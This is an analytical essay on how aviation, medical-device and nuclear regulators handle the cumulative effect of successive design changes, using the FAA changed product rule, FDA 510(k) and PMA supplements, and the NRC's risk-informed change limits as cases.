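Another commenter suggested reviewing the unaffected areas every ten years. The FAA saw no need for this, and it also rejected complete recertification every ten years as impracticable. It argued in the Federal Register notice that applying new standards to unaffected areas could be unreasonably costly and might even reduce safety, because a redesign can introduce unforeseen problems. That is a good reason not to redesign a well-understood door. The argument is weaker when the FAA has tightened a rule to address a rare hazard, because years of trouble-free service may be little evidence that the aircraft is safe against it.

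In 2012 the FAA narrowed the rule's wording. Applicants previously had to show that the "changed product" met the standards, and now they had to show this only for the change and the areas it affected. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, worried that this would lead people to judge several changes individually instead of by their total effect. The FAA replied that the amendment only matched the wording to existing practice, and that whether a change was significant still depended on the whole aircraft and all previous relevant changes.

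An aircraft can also lose an upgrade when the upgraded part is replaced. The FAA describes an airliner whose certification basis does not include a later rule on dynamic testing of seats. One owner chooses to meet that rule when installing an interior, because the owner's type of operation requires it. A later owner, whose operation does not require it, replaces the interior. The new interior need only meet the rules that applied to the aircraft without any interior, provided those rules are adequate and the change is not significant.

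The gap between an old aircraft and a new one grows because both the aircraft and the rules change. The 2000 rule took some account of both. It required the FAA to consider related revisions to the regulations when deciding whether a change was significant, although under the 2016 guidance an important new rule could not make a change significant by itself. The FAA's committee now recommends removing later amendments from the decision. This would make the test more predictable, because the same change would be classified the same way however the rules had changed in the meantime. However, a modest change would then be no more likely to trigger an upgrade after thirty years of new rules than after three years.

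Finally, adding up changes requires knowing what the earlier ones were. This is hard in aviation because companies other than the manufacturer can modify an aircraft under a supplemental type certificate. When it issued the rule, the FAA acknowledged that airlines and independent modifiers would need data to determine whether a change was significant. The committee has recommended a standard format for recording each aircraft's certification basis, which would show which rules have been updated.

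### The objection from small-aircraft owners

More than half the comments on the proposed rule concerned small aircraft and supplemental type certificates. Many firms that design modifications for light aircraft are small. The aircraft are often old, so the latest rules can differ widely from the original ones.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued the owners' case in *FAA issues tougher standards for GA alterations* ("GA" is general aviation, roughly private and other non-airline flying). It expected modifications to become more expensive and some developers to give up, leaving owners without improvements that would have made their aircraft safer. It also complained that the FAA had presented no specific safety data or study to support the rule. It argued that the general aviation fleet's safety record showed the old method worked.

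The FAA denied that the rule would discourage improvements, but in its own analysis of small businesses it accepted that some firms might abandon a change if the cost was prohibitive. It also conceded that it could not accurately predict or quantify the rule's safety benefits. It argued that it did not have to wait for an accident to justify a rule, and that the exception for impractical requirements would ensure that each upgrade was worth its cost. But the FAA can grant that exception only for modifications that someone proposes, so the exception cannot save a safety improvement that a developer drops at the planning stage.

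One commenter expected compliance to cost more than $15,000 per application, whereas the FAA had estimated an average of $3,198 for small businesses. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2001), the FAA defended the average as statistically valid, noted that the commenters had supplied no data, and left the rule unchanged.

Both figures could be right. The FAA's average included projects that would not have to meet any later rules. The FAA expected 48% of small firms' projects to have to meet them, which implies about $6,700 for each project affected. It also assumed that a typical project cost $100,000 and that the cost of most projects would rise by less than 10%. The FAA priced a new exhaust system for a light twin-engine airplane at $20,000 to $50,000, and an extra $15,000 might well stop such a project.

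The FAA made one substantial concession, for airplanes of up to 6,000 pounds and helicopters of up to 3,000 pounds without turbine engines. For these aircraft, the starting point remains the existing certification basis. The FAA must find that a change is significant in a particular area before it can require a later rule there, and the applicant can still argue that the later rule is impractical or would add little to safety. AOPA says FAA officials then wanted to start from the latest rules even when applying this exception, and relented only after AOPA objected. AOPA accepted the draft guidance for small aircraft that followed in 2002, but still considered the rule unnecessary.

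Neither side had decisive evidence, such as accident rates for similar aircraft modified under the old and new rules. The owners relied on the fleet's overall safety record, which also depends on pilots, weather and maintenance. The FAA had shown that designs could become very different from the originals, but not how many accidents those changes had caused.

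## Comparing with the last cleared version: medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices also have to assess the combined effect of their changes, but they do most of this assessment themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them modify many devices without a new submission, as long as they compare each new version with the last one it cleared. The FDA may therefore never learn of a change that a manufacturer judges insignificant, whereas the FAA sees every major change to an aircraft.

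This arrangement covers devices sold under 510(k) clearance, which the FDA grants if a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. Catheters, surgical robots and many diagnostic tests reach the market this way. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval instead, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Separate rules govern changes to those devices.

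### Version D against version A

A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before selling a device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or with a "major change or modification in the intended use". The word "could" resembles the "may" that caused trouble in the old nuclear rule, but here the possible effect must be significant. The FDA's guidance on applying this test, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" and "major" differently.

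The guidance calls the reference point the "original device", a slightly misleading name because it normally means the version in the most recent 510(k), which may be the fifth or the tenth. The FDA's earlier guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997), already required a manufacturer to submit when a change, or "the sum of the incremental changes", crossed the threshold.

In a webinar for manufacturers, the FDA (2017) gave the example of a device that goes through several versions. The FDA clears version A, and the changes in versions B and C are too minor to need a submission. The manufacturer must compare version D with A, so the changes in B and C count too. If D needs clearance and gets it, the manufacturer compares version E only with D, and a submission for E does not have to list B and C.

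A modified device is compared with the version the FDA cleared, not with the device as it was on the clearance date. If a manufacturer submits a device in April, modifies it in June and receives clearance in September, the June modification still counts as a change, because the FDA reviewed the April version.

Comparing a device with its last cleared version catches small losses that add up over several changes. Suppose a diagnostic test detects 95 of every 100 infections, and the manufacturer treats a loss of two or more detections as significant. It then makes a series of changes to speed up production, each of which causes the test to miss one more infection in every 100.

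| Version | Infections detected per 100 | Change from previous version | Change from last cleared version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | – | – | Cleared |
| B | 94 | −1 | −1 | Recorded in the manufacturer's files |
| C | 93 | −1 | −2 | New 510(k), cleared |
| D | 92 | −1 | −1 | Recorded in the manufacturer's files |
| E | 91 | −1 | −2 | New 510(k), cleared |

If each version were compared only with the one before it, none of these changes would have reached the FDA. Comparing with the last cleared version gives the FDA two opportunities to refuse. But missed infections still rise from 5 to 9 per 100, and the rule on changes never requires anyone to compare E with A.

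The threshold of two is invented, because the FDA does not set one. At the webinar, Linda Ricci of the FDA said the agency had avoided specific numbers or percentages so that manufacturers could decide what was significant for their own device. This approach makes sense for a system that covers both bandages and surgical lasers, but it also lets each manufacturer decide how to measure the cumulative change in its own device.

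### How the manufacturer decides

The manufacturer first considers why it is making the change. If it intends to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for example after patients have been injured, it will probably need a new 510(k), because the regulation covers significant effects in either direction.

For other changes, the manufacturer works through the FDA's questions on labelling, design and materials, and does a risk-based assessment. It looks for new hazards and significant changes in existing ones, considering how likely, severe and lasting any harm would be. It also has to consider whether the device might work less well, even if that would injure nobody. When it makes several changes at once, it assesses them separately and together.

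The manufacturer has to assess the risk of a change before taking any new safeguards into account. In one of the FDA's examples, customers complain that a fluid-heating device is slow, so the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater, which raises the maximum temperature. The risk of a burn moves from "tolerable but undesirable" to "unacceptable" in the manufacturer's classification. The change probably needs a new 510(k), even if an added safeguard would bring the risk back down.

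The manufacturer tests the change after assessing whether it requires a submission. If the results are unexpected, the manufacturer must reconsider a decision not to submit. But if it concluded in the assessment that the change could have a significant effect, it must submit even if the test results are good.

Some clearances also set limits similar to the fixed ones in the nuclear rule. Suppose the FDA has cleared a family of biliary stents, which hold open a bile duct, and the submission showed that the narrowest and widest were the worst cases. The manufacturer can probably add sizes in between without a new 510(k), but a stent 2 mm wider than the widest needs one.

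The FDA also gives a complete example record for a hypothetical cannula, a tube that connects a patient's blood vessels to a heart-lung machine. In 2020 the supplier stops making the coated guidewire that comes with the cannula, and the manufacturer wants to use the same steel wire without the coating. The device was last cleared around 2010, and the manufacturer changed the layout of the labelling in 2012, so it lists both the new layout and the missing coating as differences from the cleared version.

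Removing the coating changes both the material and the design, because the wire becomes slightly thinner. The manufacturer reasons as follows:

- The coating did not strengthen the wire, so a thinner wire should be no weaker.
- The tips were already uncoated, so patients' blood will not touch any new material.
- The coating made the wire more slippery, so removing it might affect how the wire moves through the other parts. However, an earlier cleared cannula with an uncoated wire did not perform markedly differently.

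Tests of how the parts work together find nothing unexpected. The manufacturer concludes that it does not need a new 510(k) and puts the assessment in its files, a step known as a "letter to file".

This cumulative comparison is easy because a new label layout cannot affect how a wire slides. If the manufacturer had instead narrowed the tube around the wire in 2012, it would have had to ask whether a less slippery wire still moved freely through a tighter tube. Neither change alone would have raised that question. The FDA's method requires manufacturers to consider it, but the example gives them little help in answering it.

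The record has to explain the reasoning well enough for an FDA investigator to follow, so ticking "yes" or "no" is not enough. Investigators can ask to see these records, but the manufacturer does not have to send them in. Some manufacturers voluntarily submit a "catch-up" 510(k) to update the FDA on changes that did not require one. When a participant in the webinar asked whether the FDA was encouraging this, the agency replied that its policy had not changed.

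If the accumulated changes cross the threshold, the manufacturer cannot sell the new version until the FDA clears it. The submission should describe the changes that triggered it, along with earlier unreviewed changes to anything that a first 510(k) would have covered. For example, it should include a revised warning but not a different resistor on a circuit board, because a first 510(k) would not have described the resistor. The reviewer therefore sees more than the latest change, but not every change made since the last clearance.

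### Software and changes planned in advance

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) uses the same threshold and reference point, but its questions differ. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, will probably not need a new 510(k). For other changes, the manufacturer asks whether they create or alter a risk of serious harm, require new or modified safeguards against such harm, or significantly affect clinical performance.

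Probability is harder to use for software because a programming error produces the same failure whenever the right conditions occur, while a worn part may fail at a predictable rate. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA tells it to rely on severity alone. Relying on severity avoids one weakness of the nuclear rule, under which many increases in probability could each be too small to notice.

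One software example directly concerns a safety margin in a surgical robot. The robot has two sets of position sensors and stops moving if their readings differ by more than a set amount. The manufacturer widens this tolerance to reduce false alarms. Its analysis finds that the instrument's tip would still stay within a safe distance, but the FDA would expect a new 510(k) because the change alters a safeguard against serious injury. The NRC, by contrast, required no approval for the lower feedwater flow because the plant still met its limits.

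Software that uses machine learning poses a particular difficulty because developers often improve it by retraining it on new data, and a submission for every retraining would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) therefore describes how a manufacturer can ask for permission in advance. The plan lists the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without further submissions. The current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps the plan's three parts and applies to devices on either the 510(k) or the premarket approval route.

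In the plan's assessment of benefits and risks, the manufacturer should compare the device after each modification with the unmodified device, discuss how one modification might affect another, and describe the cumulative impact of all of them. The FDA can therefore consider this cumulative impact before the manufacturer makes the first change. The weakness is that the manufacturer has to predict the effects of retraining on data it may not have collected yet.

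How far performance can fall then depends largely on the tests that each new version must pass. Suppose a plan allows a retrained model to detect one fewer infection per 100 than the version before it. Five updates could reduce detection from 95 per 100 to 90. If the plan instead requires every version to detect at least 94, a version that detects fewer will fail, however many updates came before it.

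The 2022 law behind these plans also limits resets. Planned changes can reach patients without a separate review, but a manufacturer that uses the changed device as a predicate must compare its own device with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, without those changes. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt similar plans, so the plans may spread to other countries.

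### The case for leaving it to manufacturers

The FDA argued in 1997 that it could not list the changes that needed review, because there were thousands of types of device and perhaps hundreds of possible changes to each, and any list would soon have been out of date. Changes were also controlled by its quality rules. Under these rules, manufacturers must generally review and approve a change internally, check that the device meets its specification, and keep records, whether or not the change needs a new 510(k). In the FDA's view, these rules are enough for many changes.

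Reviews can also disadvantage patients by delaying useful modifications. The FDA presented its flexible approach partly as a way to give patients and doctors timely access to modified devices. If the cannula's manufacturer had needed clearance to replace a discontinued wire, hospitals might have run short of cannulas while the FDA reviewed a minor change. During consultation, the agency found a consensus for keeping the basic method, although respondents wanted clearer definitions and more use of manufacturers' existing risk management.

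These are good reasons not to review every change, but they are less reassuring for borderline cases, because the company that decides whether a change is significant also bears the cost and delay of a submission. Comparison with the last cleared version gives investigators a clear standard for checking that decision, but it helps only if they open the file.

### Chains of equivalence

The FDA reviews a device before each reset, but mainly to decide whether it is substantially equivalent to its predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the differences do not raise new kinds of safety questions and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

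The predicate may have entered the market by equivalence to an older device, and that device by equivalence to one older still. Small permitted differences can add up along this chain as they do in a series of modifications. The predicate can also be a competitor's product, so a chain may pass through several companies, none of which has made a large change to its own device.

The best-known study of such a chain is *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013). It covers the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. The study uses regulatory records to trace the hip's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and identifies 95 devices going back more than five decades.

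The 95 devices form a branching family tree because a submission can cite several predicates for different parts of an implant. The study traced the ancestry of one device already known to have failed. Successful implants may have equally long ancestries, so the study cannot show that a long chain makes failure more likely. It does show that the FDA could clear a new combination of features through a series of comparisons without requiring a clinical trial of that combination.

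In *Identification of Predicate Creep Under the 510(k) Process* (2023), Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked for drift more systematically, by tracking the product code and regulatory classification that the FDA gives each device. A change in either along a chain suggests that the later device is of a different kind. They applied this method to the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found evidence of what they call predicate creep. The method could be used on many devices, but they tested it on only one. A new code also means only that the FDA has put the device in a different category, not that the device is less safe.

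AI devices provide a larger sample. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI or machine learning. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so a program that detects a disease may descend from one that did something else with the same kind of image.

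The paper describes this as a safety concern but reports only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. The small number of recalls is weak evidence of safety, because the devices were new and a recall requires somebody to notice the problem. An algorithm that misses slightly more tumours than its predicate may not produce any single event that a hospital would report.

### Fifty supplements to a pacemaker

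Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators do not depend on these chains, because they need premarket approval. After the first approval, the manufacturer submits supplements for many later changes, and the FDA reviews them. This gives the agency much more control than a letter to file does, but a long series of supplements can still result in a device very different from the one in the original application.

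Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim's *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements in the FDA's records from 1979 to 2012. The median was 50 supplements per original approval, and the typical approval stayed in use through successive supplements for 15 years. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design. At that rate, a device with 50 supplements would have 18 or 19 that changed its design.

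They also examined a sample of 64 supplements approved between 2010 and 2012 in the category used for significant changes. Only 15 included new clinical data from patients. The other 49 may still have been adequate, because laboratory tests may be the better way to check a new battery or connector. The count also doesn't measure how far any device had moved from its original design, since one supplement might cover a new factory and another a new model.

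Two defibrillator leads, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, reached patients through supplements and were later recalled because the wires could fail inside the body. These cases show that a serious defect can get through a review of changes. To find out whether supplements are riskier than original approvals, researchers would need failure rates for comparable devices approved by each route, not just a count of applications.

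## Measuring from a fixed reference design

The FAA restarts its count of changes once a manufacturer has upgraded the affected parts of an aircraft, and a device maker restarts its count at each new FDA clearance. Either agency can approve every change in a long series while the product moves further from the design that first passed a full review. Some decisions therefore seem to need a fixed reference design. In aviation, the main candidate is the decision on whether a changed aircraft needs a new type certificate.

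Under 14 CFR 21.19, *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (eCFR, 2000), a manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if the FAA finds that a proposed change "in design, power, thrust, or weight" is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" with the rules. The FAA calls such a change substantial.

A substantial change costs the manufacturer far more than a significant one because the entire aircraft has to meet the latest rules, rather than only the change and the areas it affects. The aircraft may also have to meet the stricter noise, emissions and fuel-efficiency limits for new types.

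### Compared with which aircraft?

The regulation does not specify which earlier design the FAA should use for the comparison. The FAA's industry advisory committee found in December 2024 that the guidance on this point was "silent, confusing, or conflicting". People had usually compared the new design with the baseline product, the approved version that the manufacturer was about to modify, and sometimes had not considered 21.19 at all. Comparing with the baseline product makes a new certificate easy to avoid, because a manufacturer can spread a large redesign over several versions.

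In December 2020, Congress ordered the FAA to re-examine how it handled changed aircraft. One idea was a deadline after which nobody could amend a type certificate. The research organisation MITRE weighed the costs and benefits for the FAA and advised against a deadline. It suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and deciding how far an applicant could negotiate each one. A deadline would also have measured change only crudely, since an old design may have changed very little.

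Congress also required an international team to work on the problem. The FAA prepared the team's proposals, *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), with the aviation authorities of Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. The team agreed with MITRE about the deadline and proposed measuring how far a design had moved from a fixed point.

They called this point the reference type design, which is normally the aircraft as the FAA first certified it. A manufacturer can replace it with a later version only by showing that the whole aircraft meets every rule in force on the date of application, with no exceptions. The baseline product would remain the starting point for deciding whether a change is significant.

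So the reference type design can move, but only after a full review. This condition is much stricter than the one for restarting the count of significant changes, which applies separately to each affected area and allows exceptions. In the earlier X-100 example, the X-200 kept an old rule on damage tolerance. Under the authorities' proposal, it could not become the reference type design until its manufacturer had brought that area up to date as well.

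### Why manufacturers objected

The FAA's committee opposed a reference type design separate from the baseline product. It argued that the amount of compliance work should decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate, which fits the wording of 21.19. If a manufacturer has tested each version thoroughly, the next one may need little new work, however much the family has changed since the original. But a manufacturer could then eventually produce a very different aircraft without anyone having examined all of it against one consistent set of rules.

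The committee also expected the ban on exceptions to discourage upgrades. A manufacturer could recertify almost the entire aircraft and still gain no new reference point because of one outdated rule, so it would have less reason to attempt the upgrade before the FAA required a new certificate. This is plausible, but the committee didn't estimate how many upgrades manufacturers would abandon, and its members had a commercial interest in the answer.

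Another objection was that the authorities seemed to assume each aircraft family had a single line of descent, when a certificate may cover several original models, each with its own derivatives. The committee warned that using one reference type design for all of them could become an economic barrier to new products.

Finally, many existing aircraft might already be near or past the point at which they would need a new certificate. Even a useful safety improvement could then require one, and the manufacturer might drop it because the aircraft could not meet the latest noise limits. The committee therefore proposed exempting several kinds of change:

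- changes needed to correct an unsafe condition or to keep meeting environmental rules;
- versions for special uses, such as firefighting;
- changes for which the manufacturer applies within five years of the new rule taking effect;
- any other change that the FAA finds acceptable.

Exempting safety corrections makes sense because the rule could otherwise delay them. The last exemption is much broader and would let the FAA waive the requirement whenever it chose.

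Aircraft already over the threshold would also have been allowed to grow by up to another 10% in measures such as weight, thrust and fuselage length. The committee called this relief "value-limited", which suggests that the 10% was a total allowance. If each new version instead received its own 10%, the relief would bring back the incremental comparison that the authorities wanted to replace.

The committee proposed a looser condition for later reference type designs. Parts of the aircraft could stay under older rules as long as the design met the "safety objectives" of the latest rules. The X-200 might then have qualified despite its old damage tolerance rule, if the manufacturer could persuade the FAA that the structure was safe enough.

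### The compromise of July 2026

The authorities continued to insist that the whole aircraft meet the rules, without exceptions. In July 2026 the FAA's committee accepted this, but with a different date for the rules. The FAA numbers its amendments, so a single number, the amendment level, identifies the text of every rule that applies. Under the compromise, the whole aircraft must meet the rules at one amendment level, normally the one in force when the manufacturer originally applied to certify that version of the aircraft. As with a new certificate, the FAA could still grant formal exemptions or accept other ways of achieving equivalent safety.

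A certificate could have several reference type designs, and a manufacturer could propose one in either of two ways:

- It could ask for the designation while certifying a changed aircraft.
- It could return to a version that the FAA had already certified and show that the whole of it met the required amendment level. This would need a new application if the manufacturer had to demonstrate compliance again, and it would have to recreate any evidence or test specimens that no longer existed.

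In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer applies to certify a version with heavier, more efficient engines in February 2023, when Amendment 25-148 is the latest. If the whole aircraft meets the rules as of that amendment, the FAA can designate it as a reference type design and record its key measurements on the certificate's data sheet. The next version is measured from those figures.

In another example, the same project finishes two years late, in December 2029. The effective application date moves to February 2025, so the changed and affected parts come under Amendment 25-152, which includes a newer rule on the safety of aircraft systems. The manufacturer obtains an exception from that rule for existing systems that needed only small adaptations. The aircraft can still become a reference type design because all of it meets the older Amendment 25-148.

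In the committee's remaining example, a manufacturer applies for aircraft certification in September 2016. The FAA certifies the aircraft in August 2023 with exceptions from three rules on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments. The manufacturer later modifies those areas to meet the 2016 rules, and the FAA accepts the modified aircraft as a reference type design.

This procedure closes the gaps that exceptions leave, and someone has to account for the whole aircraft before the reference point moves. However, the aircraft in the last example becomes a reference point at least about seven years after the date of the rules it meets. The committee allowed this because a long project could otherwise lose its chance of a new reference type design whenever the FAA amended a rule. But it proposed no maximum age for the rules, so a full review under the compromise does not have to use current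 standards.

Having several reference type designs also allows more growth on one certificate. Suppose the FAA treats a weight increase as large only if it exceeds 45%. A manufacturer could make an aircraft 44% heavier, have that version accepted as a reference type design, and then increase its weight by another 44%. The final aircraft would weigh more than twice as much as the original, though neither increase crossed the threshold. The review between the two steps makes this more defensible than ignoring the first increase when assessing the second.

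In 2024 the committee wanted the FAA to compare every major change with the reference type design before deciding whether the change was significant. Its 2026 wording requires the comparison only for changes already judged significant. A long series of smaller changes could therefore delay the comparison, although the FAA's cumulative count should eventually make one of them significant.

Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 supported the 2026 report as written and six, including Boeing, supported it with comments or exceptions. Piper did not submit a ballot. The vote covered all the recommendations together, so it does not show how much support the reference type design had. The committee said it still did not generally favour the idea and was describing how the FAA should proceed if it went ahead.

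### Three characteristics out of five

A fixed reference point also needs a rule for deciding how far is too far. The FAA's committee proposed one in 2024. For transport airplanes, the category that includes airliners and larger business jets, a change or accumulation of changes would be substantial if it affected at least three of five characteristics. The committee's examples include one past project that would reach three, listed as case 6, and one that would not, case 32:

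| Characteristic | What counts | Case 6 | Case 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | For example, engines move from tail to wing, or an all-metal airframe becomes all-composite | No | No |
| Airframe | Any one of: fuselage length up or down by over 40%; circumference by over 20%; exposed wing area or either tail area by over 30%; wing sweep by over 5°; or a basic structural change | Yes: exposed wing area +37%, new structure joining the wings | Yes: length +41%, wing area +40% |
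| Systems | Accumulated changes extensively affect the overall architecture or critical parts of the crew's controls and displays | Yes: separate electromechanical instruments replaced by integrated digital systems | No: many changes, but no new architecture |
| Propulsion | Engines work on a different principle | No | No |
| Thrust or weight | Either changes by over 45% | Yes: thrust +91.5%, weight +88.9% | Yes: thrust +109%, weight +66% |
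| **Result** | **At least three needed** | **Three: substantial** | **Two: not substantial** |

The committee lists case 6 among projects that were not substantial under existing practice, but notes that it would be substantial under the new criteria. Its fuselage became only 19% longer and 13% wider, well below the thresholds, but the larger wing is enough to meet the airframe characteristic. The new instruments and the extra thrust and weight meet the other two.

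The choice of reference point could reverse this result. If the manufacturer had reached the same design in two versions with equal percentage growth, each would have added about 37% to the weight, 38% to the thrust and 17% to the exposed wing area, all below the thresholds. Even if one version had included both the new instruments and the new wing structure, it would have affected only two characteristics compared with its predecessor. The second version would have affected three compared with the original.

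Case 32 shows a limitation of counting characteristics. Its aircraft has grown more in length, thrust and wing area than the one in case 6, but length and wing area both belong to the airframe characteristic, so together they count only once. Once an aircraft has crossed two thresholds, it can keep growing in those respects without getting closer to a new certificate. An aircraft could also become 39% longer and 44% heavier, with a wing 29% larger, without meeting any of the numerical thresholds.

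The result in case 32 also depends on judgement. The aircraft has a digital cockpit, electronically controlled spoilers, revised generators and power distribution, and smaller changes to many other systems, but the committee did not count the systems characteristic as affected. If the FAA decided that these changes together had extensively altered the architecture, the number of affected characteristics would be three and the manufacturer would need a new certificate.

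The committee based its thresholds on past projects, design experience and expected future projects. Of the 37 transport-airplane cases it lists as not substantial (at least one is hypothetical), only three meet the new test. This makes the test predictable for manufacturers, but it gives little independent reason to think that past practice was strict enough. The thresholds would appear in guidance because the FAA can update guidance more easily than a regulation as technology changes. That would also make it easier for the FAA to relax the thresholds, even if the reference design stayed fixed.

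A definition that the FAA's committee added in 2026 could make new certificates rarer. Current guidance requires a substantially complete investigation when "most" of the existing evidence no longer applies. Under the committee's definition, the manufacturer would have to need to re-establish "nearly all" of the evidence, with little or none reusable. The authorities had commented that reuse didn't matter if the evidence needed re-evaluation anyway. Changes to an aircraft could affect three characteristics while leaving much of its old test data usable, and the proposal does not make clear which consideration would prevail.

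### Why one threshold was not enough

The FAA's committee rejected a single limit, such as a 50% increase in weight, because the same percentage can involve very different amounts of redesign, even though such a limit would be much easier to apply. Extra thrust or weight by itself requires new work on performance, handling, loads and perhaps structural strength, but it may leave most other systems unchanged.

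The committee relied mainly on a comparison of two aircraft families. Airbus's single-aisle aircraft grew by about 30% in weight and thrust. The Cessna 560XL, a business jet, grew by up to 87% from its initial certificate, with a fuselage and wingspan about 20% larger. The committee thought that neither case called for a substantially complete investigation, and that the difference between them showed no single percentage would suit both.

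The figures do not quite prove this. They show that 30% was not too much for one family and 87% was not too much for the other, but not where either family's limit lies, so a single threshold of 100% would be consistent with both cases.

The committee's wider argument is more convincing. A low threshold would penalise a manufacturer that had left room for growth in the original design, while a very high one, such as 200%, could let extensively redesigned aircraft keep their old certificates. The international authorities had also acknowledged the problem of fairness, writing that the extent of the redesign should come first and that numbers were only an indication.

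Other single criteria have similar weaknesses. A rule based only on the number of engines would treat the twin-engine Airbus A330 and the four-engine A340 as fundamentally different aircraft, although they share an airframe and system architecture. In 2026, the FAA's committee still gave a change from four wing-mounted engines to two as an example of a substantial change. Such a change usually affects the structure and systems too, but the A330 and A340 suggest that it does not always do so.

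### What the FAA has adopted

The reference type design and the three-of-five test are recommendations. As of 5 June 2026, the eCFR text of 21.19 contained neither and had not changed since June 2000. American manufacturers must therefore still follow the existing rule on changes in design, power, thrust or weight, and the FAA must judge when such a change is substantial.

A 2024 law requires the FAA to revise some of its rules on changed aircraft, but not this one. *Changed Product Rule Information* (2024), a US paper for CAEP, an international committee on aviation and the environment, explains that the law concerns 21.101. The FAA must propose requiring public notice and comment before it grants an exception for impracticality after a significant change, and must ensure that exceptions are properly recorded. Congress gave the FAA 18 months to publish a proposal and three years to issue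 a final rule.

The FAA has kept the wider question open. Its web page for the *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee* still listed the 2024 recommendations as "Open" in November 2025. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), which took effect on 31 March, again asked the committee to evaluate whether new rules were needed. The FAA might be able to adopt the reference type design through guidance alone, since the FAA-led group of authorities originally classed the definition as a change to policy and guidance, though the group later recommended putting it in the regulations.

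The FAA does not appear to have proposed adopting the reference type design since the committee's July 2026 report. In August, the FAA (2026) extended the comment period for a separate proposal to modernise the standards for transport airplanes and their engines. The proposal is intended to make certification cheaper and faster, partly by reducing the need for exemptions and special conditions.

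## Tracking total risk and re-examining the whole plant

Comparing an aircraft with a fixed reference design shows how much heavier or longer it has become, but not whether one change has made another more dangerous. In the two-pump example, the sum of the separate increases in risk was far less than the true increase. Nuclear regulators can look for such interactions by asking for a calculation of the whole plant's risk with all its changes in place, or by having the whole plant re-examined every ten years or so.

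### Core damage frequency

Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year of operation that would badly damage a reactor's fuel. Such accidents are too rare to count, so engineers estimate the figure with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and follow each one through the safeguards that might fail afterwards. The total is

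core damage frequency = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *f* is how often a starting event occurs and each *p* is the chance that it goes on to damage the core.

The NRC uses this figure in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide applies when an operator asks the NRC to approve a change and supports the request with a risk calculation. It sorts requests by how much they would raise the core damage frequency, shown here per million years of reactor operation:

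| Increase per million years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could be protected. The limits are approximate, and a request that meets them can still be rejected. It must also comply with the regulations, keep several independent layers of protection, leave sufficient safety margins and include a plan for monitoring the results.

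The NRC acknowledges that, in theory, it could let operators drop any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and did little to reduce risk. It chose instead to allow only small increases in risk, because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

### The two pumps again

Suppose an event that requires one of the two pumps happens once in 1,000 years, and that losing both pumps would damage the core. With the failure rates used earlier, the contribution to core damage frequency is as follows:

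| State of the plant | Chance that both pumps fail | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Pump A serviced less often | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Both pumps serviced less often | 25 in 10,000 | 2.5 |

The first change adds 0.4 per million years, which is in the lowest band. If the second engineer's risk model still uses pump A's original failure rate, the second change also appears to add 0.4. The running total would be 0.8, still in the lowest band.

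With an up-to-date model, the second change adds 2.0. That puts it in the middle band, where the operator has to show that the plant's total is acceptable.

The NRC allows for models that are out of date. Ideally, the model used for a new request already includes the effects of past changes. If it does not, the operator should list the changes it has submitted for approval that are missing from the model, with the calculated effect of each and the equipment involved. The guide acknowledges that the combined effects of changes are sometimes hard to model. If the result is close to a limit, the operator should also explain the cumulative impact of earlier changes and the trend in risk.

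### A total without a limit on drift

The guide sets no limit on how far a series of changes may raise the core damage frequency. Once a change is in the model, the next increase is measured from the new figure.

A plant whose total risk starts at 40 per million years could make six successive changes that each add 9, bringing the total to 94, more than double the original. Each change would fall in the middle band, and the total would still be under 100. A seventh change of the same size would bring the total to 103 and fail. If the plant had requested the first six changes together, the combined increase of 54 would have been more than five times the level at which the NRC normally stops considering requests.

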